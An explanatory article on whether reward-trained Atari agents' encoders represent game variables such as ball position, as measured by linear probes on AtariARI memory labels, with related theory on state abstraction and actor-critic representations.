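# Atari agents whose encoders poorly capture ground-truth game variables

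## Atari encoders, game memory and linear probes

An Atari agent is a program that learns to play an Atari 2600 game from the screen image and changes in the score. These games have been a common test in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward, since *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers an emulator with a standard interface. Most Atari agents are neural networks, and their designers don't give them a list of the objects on the screen. A network learning Pong receives pixels and occasional points won or lost, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it represents the ball's position internally.

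The experiment is easier on Atari than in most settings because the console's memory contains game variables such as the position of the ball. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand, Racah and colleagues at Mila and Microsoft Research built a benchmark by labelling these variables in the memory of 22 games. They tested how well a simple classifier could recover the labels from the internal activations of several kinds of network. In an appendix, they ran the same test on agents trained by reward, which did poorly.

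### From frame to action

The emulator outputs each frame as an image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Anand and colleagues convert it to greyscale, which leaves 33,600 numbers. The encoder is the part of the network that reduces these to a short list. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it appears. In the example encoder published with their code, the first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels. Three more convolutional layers follow, producing a 9 by 6 grid with 64 numbers at each point. A final layer combines these 3,456 numbers into 256, called features, which are the only information from the frame that the agent uses to choose an action.

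A policy or value network generally works from the encoder's output instead of the pixels, according to Echchahed and Castro's *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agents that Anand and colleagues probed have a policy head and a value head, each a single linear layer. The policy head computes one weighted sum of the encoder's 256 features for each available action. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the emulator's interface, Pong has six actions: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, and left with fire. The agent converts the six sums into probabilities and draws its action from them.

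The value head computes one more weighted sum, which estimates the return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted: G = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. In Pong, the agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. A good value estimate is therefore high when the agent is about to score and low when the opponent is.

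Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that trained these agents, is an actor-critic method, which means it trains a policy together with a value estimate used to evaluate the policy's actions. After the agent has played for a while with its current weights, PPO raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the value head predicted in similar situations, and lowers the probability of those that led to less. It limits how far the policy can move in one round to keep training stable (hence "proximal"). PPO also adjusts the value head towards the returns the agent collected. Both updates pass back through the heads and change the encoder's weights. A reward-trained encoder gets no other training signal, because PPO's loss contains no term for game variables such as the position of a ball or the number of lives.

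A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so many Atari agents take in the last few frames at once. Echchahed and Castro describe this frame stacking as a way to make up for what a single observation leaves out. Anand and colleagues did not stack frames, which suits their labels, since a position or a score describes a single instant. They also kept frames at full size instead of shrinking them to the usual 84 by 84 pixels. The labels are for full-size frames, and Anand and colleagues warn in the notes published with their code that probing results on shrunken frames will not be accurate.

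### The console's memory and its labels

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of random-access memory (RAM). *The Arcade Learning Environment* points out that these bytes must hold a game's complete internal state, including its timers and the positions of its objects. In *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*, a thread on a forum for Atari enthusiasts, SpiceWare (2019) explains that the console can draw five movable objects (two players, two missiles and a ball) but has no registers that record their x and y positions, so each game's program has to keep track of them in RAM.

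RAM is also Markovian, meaning that its current contents and the player's next action together determine what happens next. A single screen image usually does not contain enough information for this. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) adds an exception for games that use the paddle controller, a knob whose current position is part of the state but is not stored in RAM. Some cartridges also had their own memory. The Atari Super Chip, for instance, added another 128 bytes.

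Each programmer laid out the 128 bytes of memory to suit the game, so the byte that holds the ball's position, for example, differs from game to game. Anand and colleagues learned what the bytes mean from commented disassemblies, in which a cartridge's machine code is translated back into readable instructions and people who have studied the code explain what the instructions and memory addresses are for. Using two sources of these, an online archive and the AtariAge forums, they found and verified the important variables of 22 games. The result is the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), software that wraps the emulator and returns a list of named state variables and their current values with every frame. Their sample frame from Ms. Pac-Man has 17 entries. The player is at x = 88, y = 98; three of the four ghosts are at x = 88, y = 80; the fourth is above them at y = 50; and the score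 and the count of eaten dots are still zero.

The labels fall into five categories.

| Category | Labels | What it covers | In Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent localisation | 39 | x or y position of anything the player controls | player's paddle (y) |
| Small-object localisation | 27 | x or y position of balls, missiles and the like | ball (x), ball (y) |
| Other localisation | 124 | x or y position of enemies and larger objects | opponent's paddle (y) |
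| Score, clock, lives, display | 49 | counters and meters, such as the oxygen gauge in Seaquest | the two scores |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | matters peculiar to one game, such as the room number in Montezuma's Revenge | none |

Anand and colleagues give the total number of labels as 308, but the five categories add up to 309. The difference comes from their Asteroids row, where the entries sum to 42 but the printed total is 41.

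Pong's six variables are a convenient example because they are visible on the screen. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) uses four of them, ball_x, ball_y, player_y and enemy_y, from the same memory labels. The paddles need no x variable because they only move up and down.

In other games, the labels correspond less closely to the full state. Breakout has 35, of which 31 are miscellaneous and include the presence or absence of each block. Space Invaders has 7, too few to give every alien its own position. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the number of state variables in Space Invaders above 40, because the grid of aliens spreads over many bytes. The same paper lists 10 AtariARI labels for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders. These counts differ from those in Anand and colleagues' table, though both sources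 give six for Pong.

### The probing protocol

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that learns to predict a state variable from a network's features while the network's weights stay fixed. Anand and colleagues want to measure what they call explicitness, the degree to which a linear transformation of the features can recover the variable. A variable is decodable by a given kind of probe if that kind of probe can recover it, whether or not the network uses it.

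The frames come from either an agent that acts at random or a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. To vary the PPO agent's play, the researchers replace its chosen action with a random one with probability 0.2. Eight differently initialised copies collect the data. The researchers train the probes on 35,000 frames, validate them on 5,000 and test them on 10,000, with no duplicates between the training and test sets. For the comparison of reward-trained encoders with two baselines, all the frames come from the PPO agent.

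Next the researchers drop the variables that hardly change. They measure this by entropy, −Σ p log p over the values a variable takes, which is zero for a constant and grows as the values spread out. They train no probe for a variable with entropy below 0.6. The choice of player can therefore affect which variables are probed, since a score that barely changes under a random player may take many values under a trained one.

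The encoder then turns each frame into 256 features, and each remaining variable gets its own probe. Each variable is a byte with a value from 0 to 255, so its probe has 256 outputs, one per value. The probe computes softmax(Wz + b), where z is the list of features, W is a 256 by 256 table of weights, b is a list of 256 offsets, and softmax converts the outputs into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct value, and stops early if performance on the validation frames stops improving. It does not change the encoder. The probe treats the 256 values as unordered categories, so a guess that is one pixel off counts as fully wrong. Zhang instead used regression probes, which predict a number, and scored them by R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe predicts.

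Anand and colleagues score their probes by F1, which combines precision and recall. For a value such as a ball at x = 100, precision (P) is the share of the probe's guesses of 100 that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the true 100s that the probe finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and lies between 0 and 1. The score for the whole variable averages the F1 of its values, weighted by how often each occurs. A probe that always guesses the most common value scores higher on accuracy than on weighted F1. Suppose the hero of Pitfall stands at ground level in 60 per cent of the frames. A probe that always answers "ground level" has an accuracy of 0.60. Its F1 is 0.75 for that value and 0 for all the others, so its weighted average is 0.45.

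A game's score is calculated by averaging the variables within each category, then averaging across categories. Anand and colleagues' per-variable figures for Boxing reproduce the game's score only when averaged in this order. Variables in small categories therefore count for more. If all six Pong variables pass the entropy filter, the player's paddle makes up a quarter of the game's score and the ball's x position an eighth. In Breakout, the paddle's position counts for as much as all the miscellaneous labels together.

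### Reference points

Anand and colleagues compared the F1 scores with three reference points. The lowest is a majority classifier, which ignores the frame and always predicts each variable's most common value in the training data.

The random encoder has the same architecture as the others but keeps its initial random weights, so only the probe is trained. It is harder to beat than it may sound, because random filters still pass on a scrambled version of the picture and a linear probe can undo some of the scrambling. Its score measures what the architecture and probe achieve without any encoder training. An encoder whose training made the state variables easier to read should score higher.

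The upper baseline is a supervised encoder. The researchers use the labels to train it together with the probe, so the probe's errors also change the encoder's weights. Its score is a practical upper limit on how well an encoder with this architecture and 256 features can capture each variable, because capturing the variables is its only training goal.

The self-supervised encoders fall between the lower and upper baselines and learn from the frames without reward or labels. A variational autoencoder is trained to compress a frame and reconstruct it, and a pixel-prediction model is trained to predict the next frame. Contrastive predictive coding trains an encoder to distinguish a frame's true future from false ones. Every method in the comparison produces 256 features from the same base encoder.

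### How ST-DIM trains an encoder

Anand and colleagues introduced the fourth self-supervised method, Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM), with the benchmark. Given a frame, the network learns to pick out the one that came next from a batch of frames of the same game. Because the background looks the same in all of them, the network has to rely on things that move or change, such as a ball or a score.

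To choose, the network needs a score for each candidate pair of frames. ST-DIM uses a bilinear score, f(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀ W φ(y), where φ is the encoder and W a table of learned weights. In effect W makes a linear prediction of the second frame's features from the first frame's, and the score is high when prediction and features line up. The loss for one frame is

−log [ exp f(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) / Σ exp f(xₜ, x*) ],

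where x* runs over all the candidates, the true successor included. With 64 candidates and a network that scores them all alike, the fraction is 1/64 and the loss is about 4.16. As the score of the true pair pulls ahead of the rest, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero. This kind of loss is contrastive, because it sets a true pair against false ones, and the particular formula has the name InfoNCE. Lowering it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between consecutive frames, that is, on how much one frame reveals about the other.

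An encoder trained to match whole frames of Boxing can do so almost perfectly by capturing the on-screen clock and ignoring the boxers. ST-DIM therefore works on patches. A middle layer of the encoder supplies a local feature vector φₘ,ₙ for each position (m, n) on a coarse grid, and each vector depends on about a sixteenth of the frame. Training lowers two losses, each summed over all positions. One, which Anand and colleagues call global-local, scores the features of the whole frame against each patch of the next frame, φ(xₜ)ᵀ W_g φₘ,ₙ(xₜ₊₁). The other, local-local, scores each patch against the same patch one step later, φₘ,ₙ(xₜ)ᵀ W_l φₘ,ₙ(xₜ₊₁). In a patch without the clock, the encoder has to match using whatever else is there, which may be only a ball.

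Because W in the bilinear form can only apply a linear map, the encoder does best when its features are linearly predictable from one frame to the next. Anand and colleagues believe that this helps it learn high-level properties of the scene. It also gives ST-DIM an advantage when its features are tested with a linear probe. PPO's two heads are linear too, but they use the features to choose an action and predict the expected return rather than game variables.

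## What probes found in encoders trained by reward

In a short appendix to their 2019 paper, Anand and colleagues probed the encoders of 22 PPO agents, one for each game, after 50 million steps of training. The mean F1 score was 0.27. On frames from the same agents, a random encoder scored 0.38 and a majority classifier 0.11. On average, the game variables were therefore harder to read from the trained encoders than from an untrained one.

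Anand and colleagues call the experiment a first attempt to examine the features such agents learn. They also cite two earlier papers arguing that model-free agents, which learn to act without learning to predict the game, have trouble encoding high-level information about its state.

### Frames from the agent, features from other encoders

The paper uses PPO agents in two ways that are easy to confuse. In most of the experiments that involve them, the agents only supply the frames on which the researchers probe self-supervised, supervised and random encoders. Anand and colleagues label these results as coming from data collected by a PPO agent, but the scores measure the other encoders. For example, the F1 of 0.41 for small objects "on PPO data" is ST-DIM's score. Only one table, the one with the mean of 0.27, reports results for the agent's own encoder.

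The two sets of results are still comparable. Both include the majority classifier and the random encoder, whose scores agree to two decimals in all 22 games, except for a difference of 0.01 for the majority classifier in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers therefore very probably used the same recordings. On these recordings, the mean F1 is 0.38 for the variational autoencoder, 0.54 for the pixel-prediction model, 0.56 for contrastive predictive coding, 0.62 for ST-DIM and 0.78 for the supervised encoder.

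The paper's best-known scores come from different frames, recorded while an agent acted at random. Comparing 0.27 with those scores would exaggerate the gap, because every encoder does worse on the PPO agent's frames. ST-DIM falls from 0.68 to 0.62, the random encoder from 0.44 to 0.38, and the supervised encoder from 0.82 to 0.78. The majority classifier's mean also falls, from 0.14 to 0.11, with the largest drop in Q*bert, from 0.29 to 0.06. This suggests that the variables are spread over more values when a skilled player acts, which makes them harder to guess.

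### Game by game

The table below combines the two sets of results for seven games. All the scores except the agent's own are F1 scores on the PPO agent's frames.

| Game | Agent's mean score | Majority | PPO encoder | Random encoder | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
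| Asteroids | 489,862 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Q*bert | 30,590 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean of all 22 games | – | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

In Pong, the most striking case, the agent won every point, with a mean score of 21, the maximum, yet the probe recovered almost nothing from its encoder. The variables could be recovered from the frames, since a supervised encoder with the same architecture reached 0.87 and ST-DIM reached 0.79 without any labels. Pong is therefore good evidence that an agent can play perfectly while a linear probe fails to read its features. It adds almost nothing to the evidence that an untrained encoder does better, because the random encoder did just as badly as the agent's.

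Boxing supports both points. The agent's mean score was 93.3 out of 100, and its encoder scored 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the random encoder.

Anand and colleagues don't break the agent's scores down by category, but the averages for these two games limit how high any category could have scored. A game's score is the mean of its categories' F1 scores, which can't be negative, so no category can exceed the mean multiplied by the number of categories. Pong has four categories and Boxing has three, which gives a ceiling just under 0.38 in both games after allowing for rounding. The ceiling is lower if the entropy filter removed a category. The player's own paddle in Pong, which is a category by itself, was therefore poorly readable whatever the other categories scored, and so was the player's position in Boxing.

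In Breakout the same calculation gives a ceiling above 0.9, which rules out very little. A mean of 0.23 is possible if the agent's encoder makes the paddle's position almost perfectly readable and the ball, the score and the blocks not at all, or if it captures a little of each. The missing breakdown is needed to distinguish these cases.

In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never earned a point, the PPO encoder scored 0.07, slightly below the majority classifier. An encoder that gave the probe the same features for every frame would score about the same, because the probe could learn only its offsets and would always guess the most common value. The random encoder scored 0.68, so the frames did contain information that a probe could recover.

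The PPO encoder beat the random one only in Tennis, by 0.41. It also beat the supervised encoder, which is supposed to mark the upper limit. The supervised score looks odd, though. It was 0.61, down from 0.81 on the random agent's frames, and three of the self-supervised methods also beat it. Anand and colleagues offer no explanation. The agent with the most readable encoder in the study lost at Tennis on average.

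The PPO encoder scored below the random encoder in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids and scored above it in Tennis. The differences are between 0.01 and 0.03 in Pong, Q*bert, Berzerk and Demon Attack, small enough that another training run might reverse them. They are largest in Montezuma's Revenge (0.61), Private Eye (0.40) and Venture (0.24), where the agents earned no reward.

The shared direction of the differences is much less likely to be due to chance than any single difference. If training were as likely to raise a game's score as to lower it, it would lower the score in 20 or more of 21 untied games about once in 95,000 tries. That calculation treats the games as independent, so it cannot rule out a training set-up fault that all the agents shared and that would shift every game's score in the same direction.

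### How much of the readable information was there

Raw F1 scores are hard to compare between games, because some variables are easier to guess than others. In Seaquest the majority classifier already gets 0.29, and in Q*bert only 0.06. A simple correction is to ask how far an encoder gets from the majority classifier towards the supervised encoder:

share of headroom = (encoder's F1 − majority F1) / (supervised F1 − majority F1).

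For the PPO encoder, the means give (0.27 − 0.11) / (0.78 − 0.11), or about 24 per cent. The random encoder recovers about 40 per cent, contrastive predictive coding and pixel prediction each recover about two thirds, and ST-DIM recovers about 76 per cent. The variational autoencoder also recovers 40 per cent, so reward is not the only training signal that failed to make the variables more readable than they are in a random encoder.

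Tennis inflates the PPO encoder's average. Without it, the PPO share drops to 21 per cent and the random encoder's rises slightly to 41, so the probe recovered about half as much from the agents' encoders as from an untrained one.

The correction also changes the order of the games. Seaquest has the second-highest raw score for a PPO encoder, 0.50, but this is 34 per cent of the headroom. Q*bert's raw score of 0.34 is 47 per cent of the headroom, the largest share outside Tennis. Pong and Boxing are each between 8 and 9 per cent. The agents in those two games came closest to the maximum game score, and their encoders are among the least readable in the set.

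These percentages are shares of a probe's score, not of the information in the features. Because near misses count as errors, F1 can be low even when the features contain a good deal of information about where the ball is. The top of the scale is the supervised encoder's score, which isn't always the highest possible, since it was beaten in Tennis.

### Limits of the 2019 measurement

Anand and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that they need "thorough investigation over different policies and models". Their table covers only one algorithm, and other algorithms train the encoder towards different targets. Deep Q-networks (DQN), for instance, learn only to predict the future reward of each action. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four algorithms, including PPO and DQN, trained on Atari with identical networks. It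 compares where on the screen the agents' attention falls, measured at the last layer before the outputs, but does not test which game variables a probe could read.

The 2019 probes also read only one layer, the 256 features at the end of the encoder. The convolutional layers before it keep a grid that follows the layout of the screen. An object's position might be readable there and lost in the final layer, or missing throughout. The table doesn't show which, because it has no scores for earlier layers. It also has no scores from earlier in training, so it doesn't show whether readability fell steadily from the level of the randomly initialized encoder or dropped and then partly recovered.

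The results also don't include the spread over seeds, meaning repeated training runs that differ only in their random numbers. Such runs can differ considerably. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, trained PPO agents on Breakout three times from each of six fixed encoders. In the first trained layer, which has 64 units, the number of units still active at the end of training differed by up to 7 between runs with identical settings. Norton measured something different on a different network, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a gap of 0.02 in one game.

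The length of training is also unclear, because Anand and colleagues give it as 50 million timesteps in some places and 50 million frames in others. Their agents repeat each action for four frames, so if a timestep is one decision, 50 million timesteps is four times as much play as 50 million frames. Either way, the agents had far more experience than the self-supervised encoders, for which the paper lists 80,000 training steps.

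The last limitation is the lack of frame stacking. The Pong agent won every point without it. An agent that sees several frames can base its play on speed and direction, and its encoder may treat positions differently. The 2019 scores therefore may not hold for the Atari agents most researchers train.

### Why nobody seems to have repeated it

Those agents usually see stacks of four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) call this input a standard in the field, and Norton still used it in 2026. A shrunken frame has 7,056 pixels, about a fifth of the 33,600 in a full one. Each pixel covers roughly two columns and two and a half rows of the original screen, while the memory labels distinguish single columns and rows. This is why Anand and colleagues warned about shrunken frames.

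Repeating the experiment requires training 22 agents from scratch on full-size frames with a larger encoder, so a researcher can't simply probe a downloaded standard agent. Probing a standard agent with a score that tolerates errors of a few pixels would take less computation, but the results would not be comparable with the 2019 table.

Goulão and Oliveira (2022), in *Pretraining the Vision Transformer Using Self-Supervised Methods*, wanted a quick test of encoders that take 84 by 84 frames. They rejected AtariARI because it covers only 22 of 62 games and requires the full 160 by 210 image. Instead, they trained linear probes on an imitation task, in which the probe predicts an action from the features. Their test works on any game and takes about 50 minutes per game. It measures how well the features support a choice of action rather than whether a probe can recover the ball's position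 from them.

OCAtari provided a second set of labels, which removed part of the obstacle. Delfosse and colleagues point out that raw memory bytes can be misleading, because a game may draw an object at an offset from its stored position, or store the position as a grid cell plus a distance from that cell. Their software converts these bytes into a list of objects with positions, sizes and colours. It covered 44 games at publication. By their count, only 16 of AtariARI's 22 games have labels for all the object information needed to play.

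Delfosse and colleagues used these labels to test object-detection programs and to train new agents. In eight games, PPO agents that received only object positions from the last two frames, and no image, did at least as well as PPO agents that learned from pixels. Positions are therefore enough for good play in those games. The researchers did not probe the agents trained on pixels, so we don't know from this work whether those agents had worked out the positions for themselves.

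Limited searches of the literature up to late 2026 found no later study that probes a reward-trained Atari encoder with either set of labels. The closest work uses a different kind of network or a different game. Zhang probed two world models, which are networks that learn to predict a game's next frames. A linear probe recovered the ball's position in Pong with an R² of 0.97 in one and 0.98 in the other. Those networks learn from the frames themselves, so their scores give no direct evidence about an encoder that learns only from reward. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies linear probes to a reward-trained agent, at checkpoints during training and after it. However, that agent plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the probes predict concepts that depend on the agent's own behaviour.

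Most later work with AtariARI has tried to improve encoders that learn without reward. In *Pretrained Encoders are All You Need* (2021), Khan, Srivatsa and colleagues took features from CLIP, an image model not trained on Atari frames. They beat the best 2019 scores in all but two games, though they used 21 sets of 512 features per frame instead of one set of 256. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023), Meng, Goodwin and colleagues adapted ST-DIM to frames with 40 per cent of the picture hidden and raised its mean F1 on them from 0.34 to 0.64.

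## The view that reward leaves the variables out

One explanation of the 2019 scores is that the trained encoders contain little information about the game variables. PPO changes an encoder's weights only to improve the agent's action probabilities and its estimates of future reward. If a variable helps with neither, training does nothing to make it readable. Two arguments for this view are that the learning signal reaching the features is narrow and that an agent can play well with very little information about the state of the game.

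### How narrow the learning signal is

Write z for the 256 features of a frame. For each action a, the policy head has a list of 256 weights, wₐ, and computes ℓₐ = wₐ·z + bₐ. The value head has a single list, u, and computes v = u·z + c. PPO's loss L depends on the features only through these outputs, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = Σₐ (∂L/∂ℓₐ) wₐ + (∂L/∂v) u.

The factors in brackets are single numbers that differ from frame to frame, but the lists of weights are the same for every frame. Each frame's gradient is therefore a combination of the same lists, one per action and one for the value. With A actions, the gradients from all frames together span at most A + 1 of the 256 dimensions, or 7 in Pong.

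The limit for Pong is actually 6. Adding the same number to every ℓₐ leaves the action probabilities unchanged, and PPO's policy loss depends only on those probabilities. The derivatives ∂L/∂ℓₐ therefore sum to zero, so the policy's part of the gradient is a weighted sum of the five differences between w₁ and the other lists. The value head adds the sixth direction.

The loss is flat in the other 250 directions. If two encoders differ only there, their agents choose actions with the same probabilities and predict the same returns. PPO's loss would therefore be the same whether an encoder stored the ball's position in those directions or stored nothing there.

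The supervised encoder can receive gradients in many more directions. Each variable's probe has 256 lists of weights, so by the same calculation a single variable can supply up to 255 directions. ST-DIM isn't limited to a few fixed directions either, because its gradient depends on the features of up to 64 candidate frames at every position on its grid.

The limit applies to a single update, so it doesn't prove that a trained agent's features lack the variables. Each update also changes the heads. The gradient for wₐ is (∂L/∂ℓₐ)z, summed over the frames in the batch, so the next update has slightly different directions available. Over millions of updates, there could be many more than six directions in total. Anand and colleagues don't report how much their agents' head weights changed direction during training.

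The limit also applies to the gradient for the features, but PPO changes the encoder's weights. Changing one convolutional filter can shift all 256 features, including in directions that affect neither head. Optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, which can push the final layer's update outside the six directions too.

Six directions could in principle store all six of Pong's labelled variables, since a position is one number and needs only one direction.

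Finally, the argument explains a lack of improvement better than a loss. A final layer that receives no learning signal keeps its initial random weights, and random encoders had a mean F1 of 0.38. If this were the whole explanation, the trained encoders would be expected to score about the same, but their mean was 0.27.

### How much of the state an agent requires

The second argument concerns the task itself. Reinforcement-learning theory describes a game as a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states with rules for how each action leads to rewards and new states. A state abstraction is a function φ that sorts the states into groups, so that an agent sees only the current state's group. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies abstractions by what they preserve. A later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh,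 Li and Littman), summarises the classification.

Three of their five types are enough for Pong. They use Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards.

- **Model-preserving:** two states share a group only if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives bisimulation as another name for this.
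- **Preserving the optimal values:** two states share a group only if Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.
- **Preserving the optimal action:** two states share a group only if the same action is best in both.

Each type allows larger groups than the one before it. The remaining two types fall in between. One preserves the action values of every policy, and the other preserves the best action and its value.

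Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid world whose state has four variables: the agent's x and y position, a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour, or raise the counter for a fixed penalty. Neither action is worth taking. An abstraction that preserves all the optimal values must keep x, y and the colour, because the colour determines the penalty for changing it. An abstraction that preserves the best action and its value needs only x and y, and one that preserves just the best action needs only x.

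An abstraction that preserves only the best action is enough for playing well, but not always for learning to play well. Walsh and colleagues report that standard planning methods and Q-learning, which learns action values, can reach a worse policy with such an abstraction, though methods that search for a policy directly may still work. PPO adjusts its policy directly, but it also trains a value head on the same features, so those features probably have to encode more than the best action.

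### Pong's six variables

The table shows how the three definitions apply to Pong, assuming the agent also has access to the ball's speed and direction, which are part of the game's state but not among the six labels.

| Variable | Preserving the model | Preserving the optimal values | Preserving only the optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball x | keep | keep | keep only for timing |
| Ball y | keep | keep | keep only relative to the player's paddle |
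| Player's paddle y | keep | keep | keep only relative to the ball |
| Opponent's paddle y | keep | keep | keep only for aiming |
| The two scores | keep, because they determine when the game ends | matter mostly near the end of the game | can go |

The scores are the easiest variables to drop. They don't affect how the ball or the paddles move, and the agent should try to win the next point whatever the score. They do affect the expected return, because the game ends when one side reaches 21. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent wins a point every 40 decisions. With ten points left to play, the expected return is less than 2 per cent lower than it would be in an endless game. With one point left, it is about two thirds lower. The agent's score therefore helps a value head predict the return late in the game, but hardly at all before that.

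The agent has to bring the player's paddle and the ball together, but it doesn't have to know where either one is on the screen. If the ball is at height 80 and the paddle at 70, the right move is usually the same as when they are at 120 and 110. An encoder that outputs only the difference, 10, gives a probe identical features in both cases. The probe then can't recover the position of the ball or the paddle, even though the encoder used both positions to compute the difference.

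The position of the opponent's paddle matters if the agent aims its shots away from that paddle. An agent with one shot that always wins the point would not need this variable, unless it uses the paddle's position as a substitute for the ball's.

### What separate encoders keep

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how little information an encoder could keep. They call an encoder optimal if it allows the lowest possible loss while using the fewest distinct codes. For the actor, the part of an agent that chooses actions, this means one code per optimal action. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one, so its actor needs only two codes, however many kinds of part there are.

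In Pong, the actor would need at most six codes. If the ball's height takes 100 equally common values and the six codes are also equally common, a probe that reads the codes can predict at most six different heights, so its weighted F1 for height is below 0.01. An agent with this encoder could play perfectly and still score lower on that variable than the PPO encoder's average of 0.09 over the whole game.

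The critic, which estimates future reward, has a different optimal encoder with one code for each possible value. In the assembly-line example, these codes don't contain enough information to choose the right action. Garcin and colleagues argue that one encoder generally can't be optimal for both estimating value and choosing actions.

They tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games designed to measure how well agents cope with new levels. They trained some PPO agents with one encoder shared by the actor and the critic, and others with a separate encoder for each. Then they estimated the mutual information between the features and several other quantities. The table shows how much each estimate changed when the encoders were separate.

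| Mutual information between | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| features of consecutive frames | −96% | +324% |
| features of two consecutive frames and the action taken between them | +23% | −48% |
| features and the future reward | +37% | +41% |
| features and the identity of the level | −20% | +35% |

The first row is the most relevant to game variables. An object usually moves only a short distance between frames, so its current position reveals a lot about its next one. If the features contain the position, the features of consecutive frames must share at least that much information. A fall of 96 per cent therefore suggests that the actor's encoder discarded a lot of information about objects' positions.

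This evidence is indirect. Garcin and colleagues did not probe for object positions, and their estimates of mutual information can be inaccurate when the data have many dimensions. The agents that Anand and colleagues probed used one encoder for both the actor and the value head. The Procgen results suggest that a shared encoder keeps much more information than one used only by the actor.

### Evidence from how agents play

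The two earlier papers that Anand and colleagues cite in support of their result both rely on how agents play rather than on probes.

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a method older than PPO, on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout. They then tested it, without further training, on altered versions of the game, including one with a wall in the middle of the screen. Their own method, which learns rules of cause and effect, beat A3C in every version, although they trained it on only 100,000 frames of a smaller Breakout.

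An agent could fail this test even if its features contained the ball's exact position, because its policy head would still use weights learned for the original layout. The training was also short compared with the 50 million steps Anand and colleagues used.

In the other paper, *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Amy Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) replaced the black background of Atari games with videos of cars driving, so that an agent has to pick out the game's objects from a moving scene. They conclude that visual comprehension is still difficult for agents, even though agents reach record scores on the original games. Difficulty with the videos doesn't show what an agent's features contain when the background is black, as it was in the 2019 test.

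In the same study, agents trained to control simulated bodies from camera images learned policies that ignored the images completely. They had learned sequences of movements that earned reward whatever the camera showed. An encoder for such a policy could output the same features for every frame. This is unlikely to work in Pong, where the agent has to respond to the ball, but the result shows that an agent can earn reward without representing the state at all.

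### Decoding the features of trained agents

Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, examined the features directly, three years before AtariARI. They trained A3C agents on six Atari games, froze them, and attached a new decoder to the layer that feeds the policy and value heads. They didn't have labels for game variables, so they used four substitute tasks:

- reconstructing the frame;
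- predicting whether the reward is positive, negative or zero;
- finding the one frame in a short sequence that doesn't belong there;
- working out which actions the agent took between frames.

The researchers trained and tested the decoders on frames from the trained agents' play. The table shows performance with frozen features as a percentage of the performance of a network trained end to end on the task. A dash means training failed.

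| Task | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | – | 71 | – | 72 | 65 | – |
| Reward | 99 | 63 | 67 | 29 | 25 | 44 |
| Misplaced frame | 91 | 33 | 43 | 38 | 42 | 117 |
| Actions | 56 | 62 | 58 | 69 | 62 | 81 |

Performance dropped by more than 30 per cent in 15 of the 21 results, and in some of them the remaining performance may be little better than guessing. In Q*bert, for example, a fully trained network found the misplaced frame 92.8 per cent of the time on frames from random play, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. If a fully trained network does about as well on the trained agent's frames, keeping 33 per cent of that performance means an accuracy of about 31 per cent.

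Shelhamer and colleagues suggest that the features are narrowly tuned to the task set by the reward. In another experiment, they erased the policy and value heads of trained agents and retrained the agents, which recovered their earlier level of play much faster than they had first reached it. The features evidently still contained the information needed to play, even though they worked poorly for most other tasks.

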